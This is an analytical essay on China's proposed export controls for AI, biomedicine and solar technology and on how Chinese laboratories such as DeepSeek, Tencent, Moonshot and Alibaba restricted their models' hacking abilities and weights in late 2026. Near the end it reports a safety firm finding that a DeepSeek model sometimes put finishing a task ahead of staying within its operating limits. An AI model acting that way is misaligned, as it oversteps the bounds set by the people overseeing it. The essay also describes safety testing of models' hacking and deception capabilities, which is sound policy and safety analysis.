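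The stated purpose of the controls is to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. The ministry's spokesperson said that if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained such technology, they might endanger both China's security and the common security of humanity. This concern about criminals or terrorists obtaining Chinese technology differs from the one Reuters reported in July, when officials feared what Washington might do with Mythos.

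This item's effect on open models would depend on whether officials apply it to general-purpose systems. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that it may matter whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive use. On that reading, the item would cover a purpose-built malware generator but probably not a general model like Kimi K3, even though K3 can develop exploits. If officials looked only at what a model can do, they could apply the prohibition to any general model that became good enough at hacking, and its developer could not obtain a licence. Several Chinese laboratories reduced their models' hacking abilities after the draft appeared, perhaps because they did not want to rely on the narrower reading.

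The ministries treat AI-assisted vulnerability discovery more leniently. They would restrict rather than prohibit technology that meets certain benchmarks, because defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do. This distinction makes sense for sales to identified customers, since the ministry could license a tool to a foreign bank and refuse it to a company that breaks into phones.

It makes less sense for open release. The ministry proposes automatic licences for developers who open-source restricted AI technologies, including vulnerability discovery. A Chinese developer could therefore publish a powerful tool for finding flaws, and anyone could use it to prepare attacks. Huang Li's proposed negative list would have forbidden that release.

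### When a large model needs a licence

The most important item for open models covers the core technologies of large models. These include the weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making a model train or run faster. The ministries would restrict their export if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
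- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The first threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A common rule of thumb shows how it compares with the second. Training takes about six operations for each parameter that the model uses and each token it reads. For a model like K3, which uses about 104 billion parameters per token, the amount of text needed to reach the threshold is:

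10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens

A model built like K3 would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens of text to reach 10²⁶ operations, and it would usually need a licence because of its size long before then. A developer could avoid the size condition by making a smaller model, but that model would still need a licence if it were good enough to enter the top ten.

None of the three conditions measures danger. A huge model would need a licence even if it were useless for hacking. A small model that was very good at hacking might not need one, unless it also ranked highly or met the threshold in one of the hacking items. But size and computing power are rough signs of general ability, and officials can check them more easily than they can test a model on a simulated company network.

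The ranking condition fits an economic motive better. Suppose a Chinese model ranks eighth in the world when its developer first considers exporting it, then falls to twelfth six months later because four better models have appeared. If it meets neither of the other conditions, it no longer needs a licence, although it can do as much harm as before. Concern about marginal risk could justify this result, since a model adds less to an attacker's options once better ones are available, but the better ones may be closed and monitored. The spokesperson also said that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue when they were no longer advanced. That makes sense as a way to protect a commercial lead, but an old technology can still be dangerous.

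The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had already used the 10²⁶ threshold. In May 2025, a Commerce Ministry website carried a Chinese summary of that rule, CCID's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025). The ministry's claim to be following international practice is therefore reasonable, although the United States never enforced the rule.

### Models trained on sensitive data

Two other items concern training data. Chinese law has special categories for data that matter to national security, of which "core data" is the most sensitive and "important data" the next. The ministries would prohibit the export of models that were trained on core data and provide a service, and restrict the export of those trained on important data.

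Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these items could apply even if the original data never leave China. For example, a company might train a model on sensitive data in China and send only the weights to a foreign customer. The concern is presumably that the weights retain some of what the model learned from the data.

The item on important data has two exceptions. One is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, do not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, and do not reappear in its answers. The developer must also take suitable security precautions. If officials measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include 30 billion tokens of important data, so the other conditions matter a great deal.

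These items protect Chinese secrets. They might incidentally keep information about vulnerable infrastructure from a foreign attacker, but they would not restrict a model that learned to hack from public code. A model that qualifies for an exception still needs a licence if it is large or highly ranked.

### The pathogen item does not cover AI

The ministries would prohibit the export of two kinds of laboratory technology for disease-causing microbes. The first, gain-of-function modification, changes a microbe's genes to give it new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The second, directed serial passage, grows a microbe in one host or culture after another and selects for a desired trait. Either technique could make a pathogen more dangerous.

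The spokesperson said the ban was meant to protect national biosecurity and human health everywhere, but the item covers only physical techniques. None of the five biomedical items mentions AI models, and the AI items that Akin describes don't mention biology. A specialist tool that designs viruses would need a licence only if it met one of the general conditions for AI, and most such tools have far fewer than two trillion parameters. An official might argue that exporting a model containing detailed instructions for gain-of-function work transfers the prohibited technology, but the announcement doesn't include that interpretation.

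The exemption for technology already in the public domain applies only to AI, so it does not weaken the biological export ban. Nor do the automatic licences planned for biomedicine, which cover restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The ministries were therefore willing to forbid dangerous biological exports outright, but they did not impose a similar ban on models that might help someone do the same work.

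The other four biomedical items concern cell and gene therapies and small interfering RNA drugs, which switch off particular genes. With these items, the ministries are mainly protecting China's position in drug development. Under the draft, companies could not sell the technology platforms outright, but they could license them abroad and use them to do research for foreign clients.

### One model, five ways abroad

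Imagine that a Chinese company has just trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It has not published the weights, used sensitive data or built a tool that meets either of the hacking items. The model needs a licence because of its size. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, its treatment will depend on how the company makes it available abroad:

| What the company does | What foreigners receive | Proposed treatment |
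|---|---|---|
| Offers it through an API | Answers only | No export licence |
| Publishes the weights | A copy for anyone who wants one | Automatic licence |
| Installs it for a foreign customer | A copy on the customer's machines | Ordinary licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Answers only, from servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Sells the technology outright | Ownership as well as a copy | Ordinary licence |

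The ministry asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. API access is exempt because the customer never obtains the weights, and so are websites, apps and other hosted services. A company providing API access would still need to watch what else it gave the customer, since a technical manual that revealed the model's design could be a controlled export.

Installing the model for a foreign customer is an export even if the Chinese company keeps all the intellectual property, because the customer can run the weights on its own. An outright sale gives the buyer ownership as well. Both transactions would also need registration during the interim period.

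A company that runs a model in its own overseas data centre sends the weights abroad but keeps control of them. The ministry proposes automatic licences for this and similar arrangements because it considers the risk "relatively controllable". That reasoning doesn't support the same treatment for open release, where the developer keeps no control of the weights.

The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, such as a phone or laptop, but it has not defined "lightweight". Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to assume that a model qualifies just because they market it as lightweight. A broad definition could let a company send fairly capable weights abroad without a licence.

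The five treatments leave companies an obvious way around the ordinary licence. A company that could not get permission to install the model for one foreign customer could publish it under an automatic licence, and the customer could then download it. Once the weights were public, the controls would no longer apply to them. The draft would therefore place its heaviest burden on private deals, even though a private buyer is much easier to identify and supervise than the public.

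### Automatic permission and its limits

The exemption for public technology is partly unavoidable. The ministry cannot recall copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, so requiring a licence to export the same weights again would achieve little. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that developers have already open-sourced would be outside the controls, and future open releases could use automatic licences.

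The ministry could still prevent harm from those future releases, since a dangerous model can be kept private. Yet the spokesperson described a process in which the export can go ahead almost as soon as the developer reports it. That appears to leave officials no time to test how well a model can hack, and neither the announcement nor the explanation mentions such a test.

This easing applies only partly to the prohibited items. Akin reads the offer of automatic licences as limited to restricted technologies, which is the natural reading because no licence exists for a prohibited export. A developer therefore should not be able to get an automatic licence to publish a prohibited malware generator. But the exemption for technology already in the public domain covers all the AI items, including the prohibited ones.

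If a Chinese researcher published a prohibited malware generator without permission, the first release would presumably be illegal, but other Chinese companies might then be free to export the same software because it had entered the public domain. The ministries could close this gap by exempting only lawfully published technology, though they still could not control copies abroad.

The proposal would still require a Chinese laboratory to apply for a licence for a new model comparable to K3, which Moonshot published without any known requirement to seek permission. Officials would at least learn of the release, and might be able to delay it. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese laboratories and foreign cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight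 ecosystem*). Colville also finds it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

The ministry has not said whether it could refuse an automatic licence. If it must approve every complete application, the licence is little more than a record. If it can refuse, the proposal would let Beijing stop an unusually dangerous model without holding up the others.

### Security, technology and bargaining

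The case for a security motive rests mainly on the prohibited hacking and pathogen items. Both cover technologies that could cause serious harm, as the spokesperson explained for malicious code. In the Global Times commentary, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences says that uncontrolled spread of the most advanced technology creates risks, and cites the malicious code item as an example. The researcher sees no contradiction between such controls and open cooperation. This view is fair for exports of purpose-built attack software, but it does not explain how a ministry worried about misuse would handle a dangerous general model that qualified for an automatic licence.

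Most of the other items are better explained by a wish to protect technology. They include chip design and the software that coordinates more than 10,000 AI chips, neither of which a hacker would need. The registration duty also applies when a foreign company takes control of Chinese technology, a much-discussed issue after Beijing ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited national security and preventing "the outflow of core technologies" as reasons for the revision.

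The treatment of solar power strengthens this interpretation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers solar the most strictly controlled of the three fields, because the controls may extend to equipment and the draft contains no exceptions or easier licences. The ministry says that solar technology has growing uses in defence, space and unmanned equipment. But it is hard to argue that a new way of making solar cells is more dangerous than a model that can break into company networks, so China's strong position in solar manufacturing is a more convincing explanation for the stricter controls.

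The ministry says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem, which would explain why the draft treats open AI models leniently. Protecting technology cannot explain it, because publishing the weights gives foreign competitors for free the same technology that a customer would need a licensed deal to obtain. The ministry also says it listened to the leading companies before publishing the draft.

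The fear of losing technology and the fear of hacking may also be closely connected. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking abilities as "strategic assets that warrant tighter export controls". An official with that view would support an export ban to keep a powerful hacking tool from both terrorists and the American government. But such an official would probably object to automatic licences for publishing vulnerability-finding tools, so Li's argument explains the prohibited items better than the draft's treatment of openness.

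A third motive is bargaining power. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is not cutting off its models now "but is making clear that it can". This threat could be valuable because many foreign companies now rely on new Chinese releases, although they could keep using the versions they had already downloaded.

Beijing adjusts some export controls as its relations with Washington change. etnet's *中國商務部暫緩實施對美兩用物項出口管制措施* (2026) reports that it will suspend its policy of generally refusing to export gallium, germanium and certain other materials to the United States from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. This extends a suspension that began in November 2025. But the AI proposal applies to every country, and the ministry says it is routine and has no particular target, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls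 on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen four days after the consultation closed, but there is no public sign that they discussed the draft.

The spokesperson also said that, under the proposal, members of the new Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization would receive more help with exports needed for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This suggests that Beijing wants to use access to the technology to build influence as well as to apply pressure. A rule designed only to prevent misuse would depend on who receives the technology and how safely they handle it, not on whether their government has joined the organisation.

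American competition may encourage the ministries to soften the draft. On 16 November the US Commerce Department named 33 consortia that will sell packages of American chips, models and applications abroad with government support, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Long waits for Chinese licences could drive some customers to these suppliers, especially those who want a model installed on their own machines. The American programme is older than the October draft, so Chinese officials may already have taken it into account, but the new packages still give Chinese companies a good argument for more exceptions.

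### What the draft reveals about concern over misuse

The ministry's stated reasons are much better evidence of concern about hacking than about biological misuse. The official announcement does not explain the draft's aims, but the ministry's spokesperson went beyond a general appeal to *anquan* (safety or security) and named malicious code, its likely targets and the people who might obtain it. The spokesperson also mentioned the dangers of pathogens but did not connect them with AI, so the draft is not evidence that the ministry considered biological misuse when it decided how to treat open models.

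The draft would probably not stop a laboratory from publishing a powerful general-purpose model. The prohibition on malicious code could, if officials applied it broadly, and the ministry might yet reserve the right to refuse an automatic licence. As proposed, though, the draft makes open publication the easiest way to give foreigners the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

The draft's timing fits concern about hacking reasonably well, since it came after the alarm over Mythos, the summer's incidents with American models and the hacking tests of Kimi K3. But it also followed the dispute over Manus, the American restriction on Anthropic's models and the ministry's July consultations on foreign access. No published evidence links the draft to a particular incident.

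Motives other than fear of misuse explain most of the 40 items at least as well. Fear of misuse is most persuasive for the ban on malicious code, where the ministry described a specific danger and left no route to a licence. For general open models, support for Chinese developers seems to have mattered more. That assessment could change if the final catalogue made automatic licences depend on a hacking test.

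## How Chinese laboratories restricted their own models in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several Chinese laboratories restricted their models more than the October draft would have required. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship without releasing the weights. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which it may keep its most dangerous models off download sites. Under the draft, a laboratory that wanted to publish a powerful general model would receive a licence automatically, so the draft gave them no legal reason to withhold weights.

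### Promises from 2024

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to manage severe risks. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found the pledge very similar to the Seoul Commitments, which developers had made at an international summit earlier that year. In both, companies promise to search for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what those models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security. Zhipu, now Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit.

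The companies did not become noticeably more open afterwards. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, did not mention any safety tests before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The newsletter thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but said that skipping the tests, if DeepSeek had done so, was extremely irresponsible. DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without saying so. Three months earlier, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported, citing one unnamed person, that the company ran such evaluations internally. Other Chinese developers also published little about safety testing. By September 2026, nine leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of their models, according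 to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 世界新聞網's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*.

These pledges show that Chinese companies accepted the idea of severe AI risk well before Beijing proposed any export rule for models. But outsiders can learn little from a voluntary promise if the company keeps its test results private.

### Z.AI warned other organisations, then published

Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it opened the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, about two months ahead of the October draft. Security researchers often do something similar when they discover a flaw, telling the software's owner and allowing time for a repair before they publish the details. Without such a warning, the first people to download a model that is good at finding flaws may find one before the software's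 owner does.

The warnings left GLM-5.3's hacking ability unchanged. They could help only the organisations that Z.AI contacted, with the flaws it had already found, and only if those organisations made the repairs in time. A criminal who uses the model against a small company's forgotten server gets as much help as before. Ding and Anderson do not say how many warnings Z.AI sent or how long before the release it sent them, so it is unclear how thorough the exercise was.

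Z.AI shared its findings with the organisations at risk and then released its model to everyone, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work. Z.AI's approach is reasonable for a model several months behind the frontier, since attackers would gain less from it, but it would be much riskier with a model as capable as Mythos.

### Tencent and Moonshot reduced hacking abilities

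Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Ding and Anderson, recent models from Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba are weaker at attack and better at defence. Defenders also need to find flaws, so a laboratory would probably do best to restrict the later steps of an attack, in which a model exploits a flaw or moves between machines. Ding and Anderson cite no test scores, so it isn't clear how large the reductions were.

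Leaving attack material out of the training data protects open weights better than training a finished model to refuse. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing the material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness". He added that no current method could eliminate the risk.

Knowing the method would also help establish the motive. A company has to choose its training data long before a release, so if Tencent removed attack material from Hy4's data, it probably decided to do so before the Commerce Ministry published its draft on 16 October. If it only added refusals at the end, it could have made the change in the few weeks between the draft and the launch. Ding and Anderson do not say which method either company used.

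Tencent appears to have acted partly on its own judgement. Yao Shunyu, its chief AI scientist, warned that same month about models' hacking and biological abilities. However, the reported changes to Hy4 concern only hacking. Tencent may have thought the biological danger was still some way off, or it may have made changes it did not announce.

In British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in without its safeguards getting in the way. But as of August, researchers at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving K3, which they believed was too expensive for hackers to run, according to The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*. Moonshot therefore probably reduced the next model's abilities because of what K3 could do, or because of the draft, rather than in response to past attacks.

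### Alibaba kept its flagship

Alibaba's decision looks like the strongest restriction of the four, since users cannot download or customise the full version of the new Qwen flagship. Ding and Anderson include it among the moves that followed official warnings about AI. But Alibaba had already kept the top version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for commercial reasons, well before the October draft. It sought revenue sharing when it reopened the series with Qwen 3.8, and if that brought in too little money, closing the next flagship would be an ordinary business decision.

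Alibaba had also reduced the offensive abilities of its recent models, which makes it harder to judge whether it withheld the weights for security reasons. If the reduction worked, the company had less reason to keep the weights from hackers. But it might still have worried that someone would retrain the model to restore those abilities, in which case withholding the weights was a sensible second precaution.

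Under the draft rules, API access would need no export licence, which gives laboratories another reason to close a model. Alibaba could therefore have closed its flagship model to avoid uncertainty over automatic licences, even if its managers thought it harmless.

Alibaba's next decision may show whether it withheld the weights for security or commercial reasons. If it publishes them once tests show that retraining does not restore the hacking abilities, security was probably an important reason. If it publishes them once a newer paid model has replaced the flagship, the reason was more likely commercial. The commercial explanation is somewhat stronger on present evidence, because it also accounts for the earlier closure.

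### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek set out its rules in far more detail. On 3 December it posted a summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in the transparency centre of its website, as reported in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek accepts the usual argument that AI makes cyber and biological attacks much easier for malicious people and can help them design and develop weapons, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

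DeepSeek assesses a model's danger by its capabilities, how it tends to behave, what resources it can use and where people run it. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that deceives them regularly. The company therefore tests what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

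The next step is to place the model in one of three levels for each risk area by comparing it with existing models:

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analyse the risk against its red lines, apply strict safeguards, obtain approval and consider a staged release |
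| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Obtain approval and also show, in an internal record, a sufficient safety margin |

For DeepSeek, a red line is an unacceptable level of risk. The safety margin is the gap between that level and the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

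An internal AI ethics committee must approve any release of weights at L2 or above. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. The mix of teams should make it harder for the team that built a model to approve its release alone, although all the regular members come from within the company.

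DeepSeek requires separate approvals to offer a model through its website or API and to publish the model's weights (Exame, 2026). The filters on DeepSeek's servers are not included in a download, so every model the company intends to publish must be tested in the four risk areas with those filters switched off.

### One strong ability in an average model

A hypothetical DeepSeek model ranks about tenth in the world overall. It is weaker than the best open models in biology, manipulation and loss of control, but it finds and exploits software flaws as well as the best closed model.

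DeepSeek would put the model at L1 in three areas and L3 for cyberattacks. The company does not combine these results into a single score, so the good ones do not cancel out the bad one. In the self-published commentary *DeepSeek设伦理委员会管开源，真能管住AI的安全风险吗？*, 硬件档案馆 (2026) considers this one of the policy's main strengths. A ranking of general ability would probably not have shown the cyberattack risk.

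DeepSeek could still approve the model for its website and API, where it can filter requests and close accounts. Before any release of the weights, the testers would switch the filters off and see how much the model helped an attacker. The company would then estimate the remaining risk and keep the weights private unless it could show that this risk was far enough below the red line.

The developers might then try to remove the model's ability to write exploits. If new tests placed the model between the best open and best closed models, it would drop to L2, and the committee could approve publication, perhaps in stages, for example by giving security companies the weights first. If the model's hacking ability fell below that of the best open model, it would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.

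DeepSeek would be stricter with this model than the October draft, under which the model could get an automatic licence even if it were large enough to need one. DeepSeek's policy is more lenient than Huang Li's proposed negative list, which would forbid publishing a model that could find serious vulnerabilities. DeepSeek could still publish a model at L3 if it were satisfied with the margin.

### Thresholds that move with competitors

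The weakest part of the policy is that a model's level depends on what other companies have released. Suppose that, on a hacking test marked out of 100, the best open model scores 40 and the best closed model 70. A new DeepSeek model scores 72, so it is at L3. Six months later the best closed model scores 90, and a rival has published an open model that scores 75. The DeepSeek model can do as much damage as before, but it is now at L1.

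Releasing an open model adds little marginal risk if hackers can already download a stronger one. This partly justifies the result, as it does the ranking condition in the October draft. But the DeepSeek model would still drop from L3 to L2 if only the closed model had improved, even though hackers would have no stronger model to download.

Competitors could also raise one another's thresholds. If each laboratory publishes a model slightly better than the last, the strongest open model steadily improves, and the upper limit of L1 rises with it. The main protection against this is a comparison with the red lines, which are based on how much harm would be acceptable, whatever other companies have done. But DeepSeek requires that comparison only from L2 upwards, so a laboratory following this policy could avoid it by always staying just behind the leading open model.

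The levels also fit poorly with what is known about the hackers who use DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed other Chinese open models in the July hacking tests, so it would probably be at L1 for cyberattacks under the new policy. But TeamT5 describes DeepSeek as the favourite AI of Chinese hackers, who like its low running costs and "very low cyber guardrails". The Business Times reports that TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs in which hackers affiliated with the Chinese government used the model throughout their operations. One group used DeepSeek to write exploit code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

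TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began to use AI in this way. Its researchers could not always identify the model used, and other changes may have contributed to the increase. The hackers wanted a model that was good enough, cheap and unlikely to refuse, rather than the most powerful one available. A policy that reserves its strictest checks for the leading models does not suit that problem well. DeepSeek could address it through the tests that even L1 models must undergo, but press accounts of the policy do not specify what result would count as a failure.

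### A margin that outsiders cannot see

DeepSeek decides for itself what safety margin is sufficient and keeps the record internally. If it publishes an L3 model, outsiders may not know how large the margin was or how the company estimated it. If it withholds one, they may not be able to tell whether the model was dangerous or the company simply wanted to sell access.

The red lines are also uncertain. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek says that they depend mainly on expert judgement in frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. This fairly describes the state of the science, especially for biological risk. But experts could disagree about how much help with a weapon is too much, and the committee that would make the final judgement is made up of people who work for a company that benefits from releases.

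Testing a model with its filters switched off is important, but it does not necessarily show the most that the model could do after someone has altered it. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention deliberate retraining, which OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss and Z.AI has endorsed. If DeepSeek omits that step, a model that refuses dangerous requests in the laboratory could look much safer than it would be a month after release.

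No Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to follow its own policy. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and the record since 2024 justifies the doubt. Independent testing can help a little, but outsiders without special access can examine the weights only after publication, too late to stop the release. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun AI found the latest DeepSeek model much safer than earlier ones and close to leading closed models in several areas, although it sometimes prioritised finishing a task over staying within its operating limits.

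### Why DeepSeek still wants to publish

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights and wants to manage the risks without losing the benefits. It argues that openness promotes academic research, economic innovation and transparency, and strengthens society's defences. According to 硬件档案馆, it also says that open models let users keep data on their own premises and reduce dependence on a single point of failure.

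The last argument became more persuasive in June, when Anthropic had to switch off two models for all users. Li supported the argument about transparency in his Global Times interview, although DeepSeek could give outside researchers private access without publishing anything.

These benefits remain when a model becomes dangerous, and a highly capable open model would be especially useful to the researchers and defenders DeepSeek has in mind. At L3, the company therefore has to weigh larger benefits against larger harms. It says the question is usually which channel to use and on what conditions, rather than whether to release a model at all.

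Openness has also been good for business. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allowed commercial use and modification, so companies could run it on their own machines and cloud providers could sell access to it. Inc. Russia suggests that if DeepSeek closed its best models, corporate customers might depend more on its cloud services. But customers who needed to keep confidential data in-house could switch to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Since DeepSeek could lose these customers, it isn't obvious that it would gain by using safety as a pretext for closing its models.

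### Instructions, expected rules or the companies' own judgement

There is no public evidence that the government ordered any of these restrictions. It could have given instructions privately, since Z.AI and Alibaba reportedly attended the Commerce Ministry's summer meetings on limits to foreign access. But Z.AI published GLM-5.3 worldwide in August.

Official warnings became more frequent in the autumn, but they did not all favour closed models. On 13 September a Chinese internet regulation magazine published an article by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, that listed six risks from AI. According to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, Chen wrote that AI greatly lowers the skill and cost needed for cyberattacks and seriously endangers China's critical infrastructure. He also complained that certain countries were using export controls and closed-source ecosystems to restrict others' access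 to technology. A company could reasonably take the article as a warning about hacking, but not as advice to stop publishing weights.

In early November, the National Development and Reform Commission said it was speeding up the introduction of safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. One of its officials said there was now broad agreement about AI's opportunities and risks, and that China intended to build in security during development. Building in security at that stage would suit open models better than rules for online services do. The remarks reported by Ding and Anderson do not specifically mention hacking, biological weapons or open weights, so they gave companies a general direction but no specific limit to meet.

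Tencent and Moonshot most likely made these changes because they expected new rules. If officials applied the draft's ban on malicious-code technology to general models, a company could lose its foreign customers. It could reduce that risk by weakening its model's offensive abilities while keeping the features most customers pay for, such as ordinary programming. Yao's remarks suggest that some people at Tencent also thought the danger was real.

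DeepSeek's policy is much harder to explain as preparation for the draft export rules, which would not have required the company to restrict open publication or test its models for biological risk.

Actualno calls the policy a direct consequence of a change in Chinese attitudes that included version 3.0 of TC260's Framework. The timing fits, but nothing else in the account establishes the link. DeepSeek's four areas leave out ideology, employment and foreign supply, which are on TC260's list, and are much closer to those in the EU's code of practice for large models. "Systemic risk" is also the EU's own term. DeepSeek may therefore have been preparing for European rules as well as Chinese ones.

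DeepSeek may also have been following its competitors. 刘 places the policy alongside recent steps by American laboratories, including Anthropic's decision to postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. DeepSeek presents the rules as precautionary commitments while regulation remains unsettled, and says it will revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*. That explanation is plausible, but writing its own rules early may also help DeepSeek persuade regulators to adopt similar ones.

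### Applying the four questions

DeepSeek gives the clearest reason of these Chinese developers. It says that cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks both bear on the decision to publish weights. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot took measures against hacking, but report none against biological risks. They give no reason for Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its flagship model.

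Only Alibaba has kept a model's weights from the public. DeepSeek's rule could lead it to withhold a future model's weights, but the company has not named a model that it will keep closed. Its strongest published models have trailed the leading American models at hacking, so it may not have to apply the L3 rule to cyberattacks for some time. The reductions at Tencent and Moonshot would limit the damage from any weights those companies publish, unless retraining reverses the reductions. Z.AI's warnings gave some defenders a head start but did not restrict the model.

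The restrictions came after plenty of evidence about hacking, but no similar incident explains the biological part of DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek seems to have based that part on forecasts and expert opinion, which is evidence that at least one leading laboratory takes the biological danger seriously before anyone has been harmed.

Commercial interest explains Alibaba's decision at least as well as security concerns do, and expected export rules explain much of what Tencent and Moonshot did. Neither explains very well why DeepSeek promised to withhold a model that the government would apparently let it publish. The promise will be more convincing if DeepSeek keeps it when a rival is about to release a similar model and DeepSeek's own customers want the weights.
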